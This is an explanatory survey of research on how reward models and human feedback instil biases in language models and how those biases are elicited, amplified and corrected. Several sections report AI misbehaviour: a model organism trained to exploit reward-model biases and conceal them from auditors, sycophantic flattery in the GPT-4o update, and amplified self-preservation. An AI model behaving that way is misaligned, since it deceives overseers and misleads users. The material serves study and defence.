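The TruthfulQA result is hard to trust, though the dataset should be the best test of errors that many people share. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the rule against contradictions used the correct answers, because it forced all the true answers to a question to have one label and all the false ones to have the other. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are among the false answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. The rule made the model give all three the same label, so if it could tell that one was wrong, it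 got the others right as well.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46%. But they found that much simpler methods worked nearly as well as correct labels. In each round, they had the model label some examples, removed contradictions, and showed it the resulting labels as examples in the next round. This recovered 83–100% of the gap between the model's accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones.

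So the broader finding holds up better than the particular method. Models contain a good deal of knowledge about these tasks, and a few examples, sometimes even with random labels, are enough to bring it out. But with about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels improved accuracy by roughly another 10 points, while the unsupervised methods gained less, and mostly nothing. Larger sets of correct labels probably taught the models something new.

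ICM can also be used to train a general assistant. Wen and colleagues used it to label 5,000 pairs of answers with an early version of Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on the labels, and trained an assistant with that reward model. A second assistant learned from a reward model based on Anthropic's human labels. Another Anthropic reward model scored the two assistants about equally on average, with the unsupervised one ahead on chat and safety and behind on maths and code. In the first version of the study, Anthropic reported that an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku won 60% of comparisons against its human-supervised counterpart. In both cases a reward model was the judge, so answers that matched any bias it had would have scored higher.

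### A preference for the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They made pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Without any example of this preference, the model did no better than guessing.

This is a failure if the developer wants poems about the sun. But if a group of raters had simply rewarded every mention of it, the developer would be glad that the model ignored their habit. Comparing human labels with labels from an unsupervised method might therefore help to find biases peculiar to a group of raters. Where the labels disagreed, a person would still have to decide whether the raters had a bias, a legitimate preference or better information than the model.

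It would be much less useful for biases that are common in human writing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains ICM and similar methods as a search for labels that are simple to describe, given what a model learned from its initial training. If many people believe something false, that training may have made the false belief simple to describe too. Shrivastava and colleagues also warn that such methods may fail where "some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong".

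### When something stands out more than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this concern in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In place of ICM, they repeatedly fed the model's own labels back to it, a method that needs much less computation and has similar accuracy. They also used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One kind needs no labels and looks for a pattern in the activity that gives a claim and its denial opposite scores. Another kind was trained on correct labels for an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that it would recognise truth in general.

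In the mathematics test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem. In one version, the question said that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense of its verbs usually by less than 2. The professor's opinion presumably stood out more to the model than punctuation or grammar did.

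The methods did worse on LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement had separate labels for accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. The methods' answers matched political leaning when the question was whether a statement was left-wing, but almost every method's answers still matched leaning better than accuracy when the question was whether the statement was factually correct. The only exceptions combined many probes.

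The result was similar on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from a news site. The task was to identify sexually explicit comments, but all but one of the methods matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The exception was the method that fed back the model's labels.

A method that follows a professor's opinion instead of the mathematics would be a poor check on biased judges. These experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model by current standards. More capable models may represent the truth more prominently, but they probably also represent people's opinions more prominently, so it isn't clear that scale alone would help.

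The label-free probes also don't show whether a high score means true or false. If a probe scores every true claim high and every false one low, reversing all the scores separates claims from their denials equally well. Canavan and colleagues chose the direction that agreed better with the correct labels. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity in people's choices. The method can't settle the direction by itself, but a few trusted answers would be enough.

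The methods also gave scores that were too confident on questions without a correct answer. On a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, their scores were about as confident for the opinions as for the mathematics. A developer who used one of these methods to check the necklace judgement might therefore get a confident score on a matter of taste.

Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed. Unsupervised methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels, and without those labels nobody can tell whether the methods have worked.

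### Asking a model about its own tendencies

A model may know the right answer about drug interactions and still not know that training has made it too reassuring. Betley and colleagues' *Tell me about yourself* (2025) tested whether models know how training has changed their behaviour. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they trained models to make risky choices, and the models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked about their attitude to risk. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mentions that a model trained on insecure computer code could also state that the code it wrote was insecure.

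Later work found more precise self-knowledge. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices by giving randomly chosen weights to features of the options. The model could then report those weights accurately without seeing its own choices, and further training improved its reports. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small adjustment to a model's weights was enough to produce such self-descriptions. The internal representations behind them were specific to each subject, so a model that can describe its preference for risk may be unable to describe its preference for long answers.

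Ordinary models seem to know much less about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine kinds of test, including some for flattery, cheating and lying under pressure, and then asked each model to predict its own behaviour under different conditions. In one test, a user disputes the model's correct answers to exam questions, and the model has to predict how often it will give way in each subject. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, but it did give way, more often in some subjects than in others.

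The table shows how well different predictions matched what the models did. A correlation of 1 would be perfect and 0 would be useless.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the test questions | 0.24 |
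| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI in general, and other models' answers about themselves predicted it slightly better than either. Newer and larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves. Asking about "you" also made the answers more flattering, with models predicting rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

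Betley and colleagues' models may have done so much better because each had learned a tendency from data designed to instil it. A slight preference for longer answers, mixed in with everything else that raters reward, is probably harder to detect. The two kinds of study also test different abilities, since a model can correctly describe itself as risk-seeking without being able to predict which situations will make it take the most risks.

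A model that says it pads its answers may therefore be right only because it was trained on text about AI assistants padding theirs. Its statement could still be useful to a developer, but it isn't evidence of what the raters taught this model. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training.

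### A model that had read about its judges' biases

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model that had learned about biases in reward models, exploited them and hid that it was doing so. They then had four teams investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B and released the resulting model.

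The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films, give the population of any country they mention, or put chocolate in recipes. Real reward models don't have these biases, so the model could not have learned about them elsewhere.

Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer exploited more of the biases, leaving out every example that involved any of five biases. The model still began to exploit those five more often. Its earlier training text had described them, but it had never been rewarded for acting on them.

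At this stage the model could also explain what it was doing. In one conversation, a user asked why it had ended an answer about photosynthesis by recommending documentaries. The model replied that this came from a bias in the reward models used to train it, and that such biases did not reflect what people preferred.

A model can therefore know that a judge is biased without correcting for it. This model had the information it needed to ignore the bias, but it used that information to exploit biases that its training examples didn't cover. Similarly, a model that knows human raters mistake length for thoroughness could use that knowledge to pad its answers more skilfully.

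The experiment shows only that this can happen. The researchers deliberately rewarded exploitation and told the model about the biases in plain language, whereas an ordinary model would have to work them out from its ratings or from what people have written about raters. The outcome also depended on the training method, not only on the model's knowledge of the biases. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, without contrasting them with low-scoring ones, its exploitation spread less well to the biases they had left out.

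The final stage trained the model to conceal its behaviour. Another AI questioned it in many ways, and further training favoured replies that revealed nothing. Afterwards the model almost never admitted to its biases, even when the questioner already knew about them, so a developer could not have learned much by asking.

### Getting the model to admit it

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) recovered the concealed knowledge by giving the model a second, "honest" persona. They added a small set of weights that is off while the model answers a user, then switches on so the model can review its answer. Because the added weights are off during the answer, training them for honesty can't change how the model normally behaves.

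They trained the persona on example reviews written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each task, Claude had seen the answers the model gave with and without instructions that encouraged bad behaviour, so it was better placed than an ordinary reviewer to identify what had gone wrong.

Dietz and colleagues then tested the persona on the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained. Half of the answers it reviewed exploited one of the invented biases. The persona flagged 96.6% of these and passed 95.3% of the others. Without the added weights, the model reported none of the exploiting answers. An ordinary Llama 3.3, which had not been trained on text about the biases, flagged 46.1% of them, presumably because some looked odd. In its written reviews, the persona often named the bias behind an answer, which a model without that training could not have done.

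Another version of the persona, trained without any examples of flattery or of exploiting rewards, still flagged 96.3%. But these figures come from single training runs and from the wording of the review request that performed best. The method also relies on Claude's reviews being right. If Claude and the model share a bias, the persona may learn to approve of it.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to get models to describe their tendencies without giving them a particular answer to review. They trained hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known habit, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single set of extra weights, the adapter, to make each version describe its own habit. When they attached the adapter to a new version of the model, that version could sometimes describe its habit even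 if the adapter's training had not included that habit.

They also attached the adapter to the model with the 52 invented biases. Across 100 general questions, the model admitted to 16 biases, compared with two without the adapter. One of the 16 was a bias it had read about and begun to exploit without being trained to. It never said that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model, the aim that connected all the biases.

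An adapter trained this way may be least reliable on the biases that matter most here, those the model learned from its raters. Shenoy and colleagues tested two habits and found that the model described them in 22–26% of its answers when they were added after the adapter was trained, but in only 8–10% when they were built into the model beforehand. A bias from a developer's usual raters would also be in the model beforehand if the developer trained the adapter on the finished model.

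The adapter also produces many false reports. When the model had no implanted habit, it often reported one from the adapter's training data. A developer who didn't already know about a bias would therefore have to check each report against the model's behaviour.

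## How does bias settle in the weights, and does further training amplify it?

A bias can enter a model's weights from the pretrained model it starts from, from the judgements, or from the optimisation that trains it on scores. Further training often amplifies the bias. A model trained to maximise a slightly biased score can come to show the bias in nearly every answer. It can also pick up a habit that no judge favoured, if that habit happens to occur in good answers. But training makes a bias rarer when the reward model gives biased answers lower scores.

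### Love or freedom

A reward model usually starts out as a pretrained language model, which may already have leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether these leanings survive training on comparisons. They had reward models score every entry in their vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question. When the question was about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

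To test whether this was a fluke, the researchers put 54 versions of the question to ten leading reward models and compared how they ranked words that psychologists associate with agency (individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills") and with communion (relationships, such as "friends" and "family"). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When asked for the worst thing ever, the models showed the reverse pattern, so they weren't simply scoring the same words higher whatever the question.

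The difference had a Cohen's *d* of 0.40–0.43, a moderate effect. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual values. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring words included five communion words, such as "love", and no agency words, such as "freedom". The Llama-based models' top ten included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

Two reward models that learned from the same comparisons can give different answers without either being mistaken. The difference counts as a bias only because a reward model's scores are supposed to reflect what raters prefer, and this difference can't come from the raters, whose comparisons were the same for both models.

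Christian and colleagues found the same split in the pretrained Gemma and Llama models, before any preference training. They also compared the two families with a formula that treats the difference between any two language models as a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \log \pi_2(y \mid x) - \log \pi_1(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. Up to a constant and a scale, this expression is the reward that would turn the first model into the second. The researchers calculated the reward that would turn a small Gemma into a small Llama, weighting each word by how likely the models were to use it. Out of about 85,500 entries, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second from last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally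 grew with model size.

They then trained their own reward models, with identical settings, to see how much preference data would remove the difference. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed early, and stopped changing about a third of the way through. Across runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, more data left a smaller gap, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even then, reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from the other two. Another team's pair of reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the original model's abilities, had a clear gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

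The trained models were small and the test used single words, so the figure of 100,000 is not a general rule. Ordinary comparisons probably contain little about whether freedom matters more than love, so the starting model would determine those scores. If so, removing wrong labels would not help, because no label caused the difference. The same may be true of the preference for length described in *Aligning to Illusions*, which grew when researchers scrambled the labels. Training two reward models from different starting models on the same judgements could show which scores the judgements had not determined, but it would miss any preference that both starting models shared.

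### Reward models and dialect

A model can learn a bias from wrong judgements, or keep one it already has because the judgements leave something out. Both may happen with dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black Americans speak. It took a benchmark of prompts in mainstream American English, each with a better and a worse answer, and converted the prompts and answers into African American English using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked.

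On average, the reward models were 4 percentage points less accurate on the converted text, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. For example, when a user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly preferred a refusal. When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred the answer that gave a PIN.

All 17 models also scored the mainstream version of a text higher than its African American English version, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. They did so even when the user had written in African American English, so a policy trained on these scores would learn to answer such users in the mainstream variety. Some users may prefer that. In earlier research that the study cites, speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that used standard English.

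The evidence is weaker for text written by people. On pairs from social media and transcribed speech, six models favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured African American English and two had no clear preference. Some of the large effect on converted text may therefore come from awkward conversions. However, the human-written texts were not responses to prompts, so the researchers had to score them with an empty prompt, which is an unusual task for a reward model.

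The study doesn't establish where the bias came from. Raters may have marked the dialect down, since people who don't speak it often perceive it as rude or offensive. The preference data also contained little of the dialect, so the reward models had few examples from which to learn what a good answer in it looks like. The starting models may also have seen too little of it, because African American English makes up only 0.007–0.18% of the documents in major datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). Correcting the raters' judgements might therefore not remove all of the bias.

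### What raters recognise, and what they don't

Preference training seems to reduce openly stated prejudice more than prejudice that shows only in how a model treats people. The best-known evidence comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave language models a tweet in African American English or in standard English and measured which adjectives, such as "intelligent" or "lazy", the models predicted for its writer. The prompts never mentioned race. For comparison, the researchers asked the models directly about African Americans.

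The table compares GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-3.5 but not GPT-3. The figures show how favourable each model's strongest associations were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| What the prompt revealed | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The person's race, stated directly | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only the person's dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the top row is statistically significant, but the small change in the bottom row is not. The hidden associations also affected decisions. Hofmann and colleagues tested models in imaginary trials where a defendant's words were the only evidence. Overall, the models chose to convict 68.7% of the time when those words were in African American English and 62.1% when they were in standard English.

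Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers and raters know about open racism and train models to avoid it, but that common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are now old, and they presumably differed in more than human feedback, so comparing them can't show that feedback alone caused the change.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided that problem by doing the training themselves. They applied three kinds of preference training to Llama 3 8B, and one of them to Mistral 7B, and measured the models' associations before and after. The hidden associations kept the same general pattern under every method, while the open ones changed more easily. This partly supports the earlier finding, but the details differ. In Llama 3, both very favourable and very unfavourable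 traits were associated with African American English, and neutral traits with standard English. The models' open associations with African Americans also remained unfavourable on average after training.

The order of training mattered too. When Barnhart and colleagues trained Llama 3 to follow instructions before the preference training, its hidden associations with personality traits moved by an average of 0.05 on their scale, instead of 0.18. Translating the preference data into African American English shifted the associations towards that dialect but did not remove the underlying pattern. All of this training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Training all the weights might have had a larger effect.

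In another experiment, preference training and other alignment training made hidden bias worse. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) had versions of Llama 3 70B match the words "black" and "white" with negative and positive words. An unbiased model would match "black" with the negative words half the time. The version without alignment training did so 64.1% of the time and the aligned version 91.4%, even though the aligned version showed less bias when asked openly about race. When the prompt included racial names, aligned models did so only 38.5% of the time. Without a clear sign that the subject was race, the aligned model apparently treated "black" and "white" as colours and so did not apply any caution it had learned.

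These studies disagree about whether preference training leaves hidden bias unchanged or makes it worse, but none found that it removes the bias. A developer who tested for prejudice only by asking the model about race directly would see an improvement and might conclude that the problem was solved.

### How a small bonus becomes a habit

The biases so far are mostly moderate tendencies in a model's scores or associations. Optimisation can turn a tendency of this size into something the policy does almost every time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why, starting from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to earn high scores without drifting too far from the starting policy. If training finds the best possible balance, the new policy is

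$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting policy, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the penalty for drifting is weaker. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

Suppose two kinds of answer are equally good, but the reward model adds a bonus $b$ to one of them. The odds that the policy gives the favoured kind then grow by a factor of $e^{\beta b}$. The table applies this to the earlier examples of the 0.2-point lead for falsely reassuring answers about drugs and the half-point bonus for length. In both cases, the starting policy gives the favoured kind half the time.

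| Optimisation pressure $\beta$ | Falsely reassuring answers (lead of 0.2) | Longer answers (bonus of 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 62% |
| 5 | 73% | 92% |
| 10 | 88% | 99% |
| 20 | 98% | over 99.9% |

At a pressure of 1, the policy gives the favoured answer as often as the raters chose it. At higher pressures it gives that answer more often than they did, because always giving the slightly higher-scoring answer earns more reward than copying the raters' mix of choices. The raters' nearly even split on the drug answers therefore became a clear preference in the policy.

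Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and 0 if it does not. Training changes how often the policy shows it by

$$\frac{\text{Cov}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

where both the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's answers. The covariance is positive if answers with the behaviour tend to carry more of the exponential weight, in which case training makes the behaviour more common. If it is negative, training makes the behaviour rarer.

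The formula also shows that a behaviour can stay rare even when it is rewarded, if the starting policy seldom produces it. If that policy pads only one answer in 1,000, a half-point bonus at a pressure of 5 raises the share to just over 1%. At high pressure, the exponential gives the highest scores disproportionate weight, so a few biased answers with exceptionally high scores can make a behaviour more common even if biased answers score lower on average.

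Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect without changing the weights. If answers tie on everything else, even the smallest bonus for a feature decides which one is selected. A feature that appears in 20% of answers would then appear in $1 - 0.8^{16} \approx 97\%$ of those selected from batches of 16. Real answers differ in many other ways, so the effect is usually smaller. Training the policy on the selected answers would put the bias into its weights.

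To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion, or had the user dispute the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 sycophantic answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The sycophantic answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling made sycophantic answers more common on those prompts as N grew, and rarer on the rest.

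The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, and stronger optimisation helped on those prompts, so the result is more encouraging than the table might suggest. But an average over all prompts could hide the ones where stronger optimisation did harm. The experiment also doesn't show that raters caused the bias in the scores, and the theory assumes ideal training with unlimited data.

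### A bias that no judge favoured

The covariance formula is the same whether biased answers score higher because raters like the bias or because the answers are better in some other way. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) presents an extreme example of the second case.

One experiment used a model based on Qwen2.5-7B, trained so that when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of its answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the others were poor and did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers became a preference pair. In 41% of these pairs only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. When people did the ranking in a separate survey, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

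When two answers had similar content but only one mentioned AI, the judge, GPT-4.1, chose the one that didn't 79% of the time. Its labels were therefore mostly right about quality, but they didn't record that quality was the reason. The reward model trained on them learned to favour the word "AI" as well as quality, and scored the answer with "AI" higher in 77% of similarly matched pairs.

The table shows how often the models' answers mentioned AI before and after optimisation. The "clean" models in the bottom two rows had no built-in link between mentioning AI and quality, but their reward models learned from the first model's preference data.

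| Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strong link to quality, trained on the preferences | 19% | 100% |
| Strong link, best of 16 answers | 20% | 60% |
| Strong link on all prompts, best of 16 | 45% | 97% |
| Weak link, best of 16 | 11% | 33% |
| Negligible link, best of 16 | – | no increase |
| Clean Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 10% | 21% |
| Clean Llama-3.2-3B, reinforcement learning | 11% | 15% |

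The control with a negligible link shows that optimisation doesn't amplify every habit a model has. The word spread only when it was linked to better answers, though even a weak link was enough to triple its frequency.

Hahm and colleagues also replaced their reward model with four public ones that scored answers without the word higher when the content was similar. Best-of-N sampling still made the word more common, because the answers that contained it were better. So a developer with accurate labels and a reward model that doesn't favor the bias could still select more and more biased answers, and wouldn't find the cause by searching for wrong labels.

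The same process amplified nine other biases under best-of-N sampling, including sexism, promotion of Tesla or Coca-Cola, and a desire for self-preservation. The effect also appeared when only 5% of the preference data linked the word with quality and the rest was ordinary. Several existing methods for making reward models more robust either failed to stop the amplification or lost much of the gain in quality.

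Hahm and colleagues created the link on purpose, and they say that whether anything like this happens in ordinary training is an open question. A link as strong as theirs seems unlikely to arise by accident. Weaker links are probably common, since lists and jargon often accompany careful answers. The experiments with a weak link and with clean models are therefore the better guide to ordinary training. In those experiments the bias grew by 4 to 22 percentage points, which is far from 100% but enough to matter if the bias is political or commercial.

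### The GPT-4o update

A well-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of why an update made its model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

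Some invented numbers show how a change of balance could have such a large effect. Suppose the main reward takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and the users' ratings add 0.5. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, flattery loses 0.14 points overall. If the weights are equal, it gains 0.10. With a starting rate of 50% and a pressure of 20, the formula above puts the rate of flattering answers at 6% in the first case and 88% in the second, even though the users' ratings favour flattery equally in both.

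Thumbs ratings may be especially prone to this problem because the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that such raters will reward agreement more than independent raters would, since people who write their own prompts are likely to share any false belief in them.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. Those users were probably much like the ones whose ratings had helped train the model, so their approval was weak evidence that the ratings had been sound.

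The release finished on 25 April, and by 27 April OpenAI could tell from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It first changed the model's system prompt, which reduced much of the harm but left the tendency in the weights, and then spent about a day replacing the model with an earlier version.

In this case, user ratings plausibly contributed to a serious bias in a deployed model, but it is unclear how much, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published an experiment that separates their effects.

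### Can unrelated data carry a bias?

Developers often train models on text that other models have written. Research on *subliminal learning* suggests that this can pass on a bias even when developers delete every example that shows it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiments, published by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to answer "cat" when asked about its favourite animal.

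Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with more animals and found that the effect depends heavily on how the model is trained. They used LoRA and varied its *rank*, which controls how complex a change the added weights can make. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Other animals peaked at different ranks, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

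How often the student mentioned wolves also depended on the system prompt. The student had been trained on the numbers with Qwen's default system prompt, which begins by naming the model. Without it, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. When both training and testing used a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9% at rank 8. Most of the effect came from what the added weights did at the position of the model's name.

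One explanation is that a restricted set of weights can't copy the teacher's slightly unusual numbers without also making the model favour the animal, whereas a larger set can.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. This fits the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's training service, whose workings OpenAI doesn't publish. The experiments also used text that a teacher model wrote, not verdicts it gave as a judge. They are a reason to be careful when a biased model generates training data, even if the data look harmless, but they don't show that comparisons between answers carry hidden traits in the same way.

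### The errors that remain are the ones reviewers miss

Optimisation can also change which mistakes a model makes. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) make this argument about AI agents that do AI safety research. They assume that the agents are not trying to deceive anyone, but worry that training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't.

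A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose 80% of an agent's reports are sound, 10% contain an obvious error that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 10% contain a subtle error that they catch 10% of the time. The agent loses a point whenever reviewers catch an error. The table uses the earlier formula with a pressure of 4.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with an obvious error | 10% | 0.3% |
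| Reports with a subtle error | 10% | 7.7% |
| All reports with an error | 20% | 8.0% |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 50% | 13% |

After training, the agent makes fewer errors of both kinds, but reviewers now find a problem in only about 1% of reports. If they still believed that they caught half of all errors, they would estimate that about 2% of reports contain one, when the true rate is 8%. The result would be worse if some subtle errors made a report more convincing, because training would then reward them, as it rewarded the falsely reassuring answers about drugs.

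Bowkis and colleagues expect this to matter most on tasks that have no clear test of success and where people tend to err in the same direction. One such task is deciding whether an experiment on a small model is informative about a much more powerful one. They add that AI agents may make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, because human researchers don't make them, and may produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

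Many reports may also share the same mistakes. Agents trained with the same reward model inherit its biases, so ten papers by such agents might all rest on the same false assumption. Someone who treated the papers as ten independent pieces of evidence that a new system was safe would be far too confident, even if each paper was reasonable given its assumptions.

Bowkis and colleagues argue for this effect but don't test it or estimate its strength. Human research also contains undetected errors, and scientists usually find them eventually because later work fails or contradicts them. Similarly, people noticed the GPT-4o update's flattery within days because it was easy to see. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety research can rely on later failures to reveal its errors, since the failure that exposed a mistaken safety assessment might be the release of a dangerous system.

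## Which corrections work, and what does each take on trust?

Several corrections work well on biases that people can name and test for, such as a preference for long answers. All of them rely on something besides the judgements. Trusted labels rely on the people who supply them, and label audits rely on most labels being right. The corrections in this section rely on a list of known biases, another model, judges making different mistakes, or a limit to how often people are wrong. When the assumption behind a correction fails, the bias usually stays, and some corrections make it worse.

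### Taking a bias out of a finished reward model

Developers who already know about a bias can sometimes remove it without retraining the reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried this on five reward models, including some of the best available.

A reward model turns each question and answer into a long list of numbers, $h$, before it computes a score. To find the part of $h$ that records length, the researchers took correct solutions to school maths problems and made a padded version of each. They subtracted the average $h$ of the concise solutions from the average $h$ of the padded ones, and scaled the result to get a direction $p$ of length 1. They then replaced $h$ with

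$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

which removes whatever part of $h$ points along $p$. If the final layer multiplies $h$ by weights $w$, the repaired score is

$$r - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

The correction therefore subtracts everything that $p$ contributed to the score, including anything useful that the model records along the same direction.

The oldest of the five models had the familiar bias towards longer solutions. It did no better than chance at telling right solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but usually picked the right one when that one was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to prevent length bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a concise wrong solution above a padded right one. The correction made accuracy depend less on length in both cases.

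The correction also worked when the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems. The average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The gain was small, but the original bias on this task was also small.

The same method reduced a bias against admitting doubt. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" had lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. After the correction, the models still preferred direct answers on questions they ranked correctly, but preferred hedged answers on questions they got wrong. The effect of a related correction, for answers labelled with low, medium or high confidence, depends on its strength. At full strength, it raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered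 it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, which did best at half strength. A developer needs questions with known answers to choose the strength.

The corrections reduced general accuracy only slightly. On RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst. Fein and colleagues had set 5 points as the largest acceptable loss. That limit is generous, because about 5 points separate the top five models on the test.

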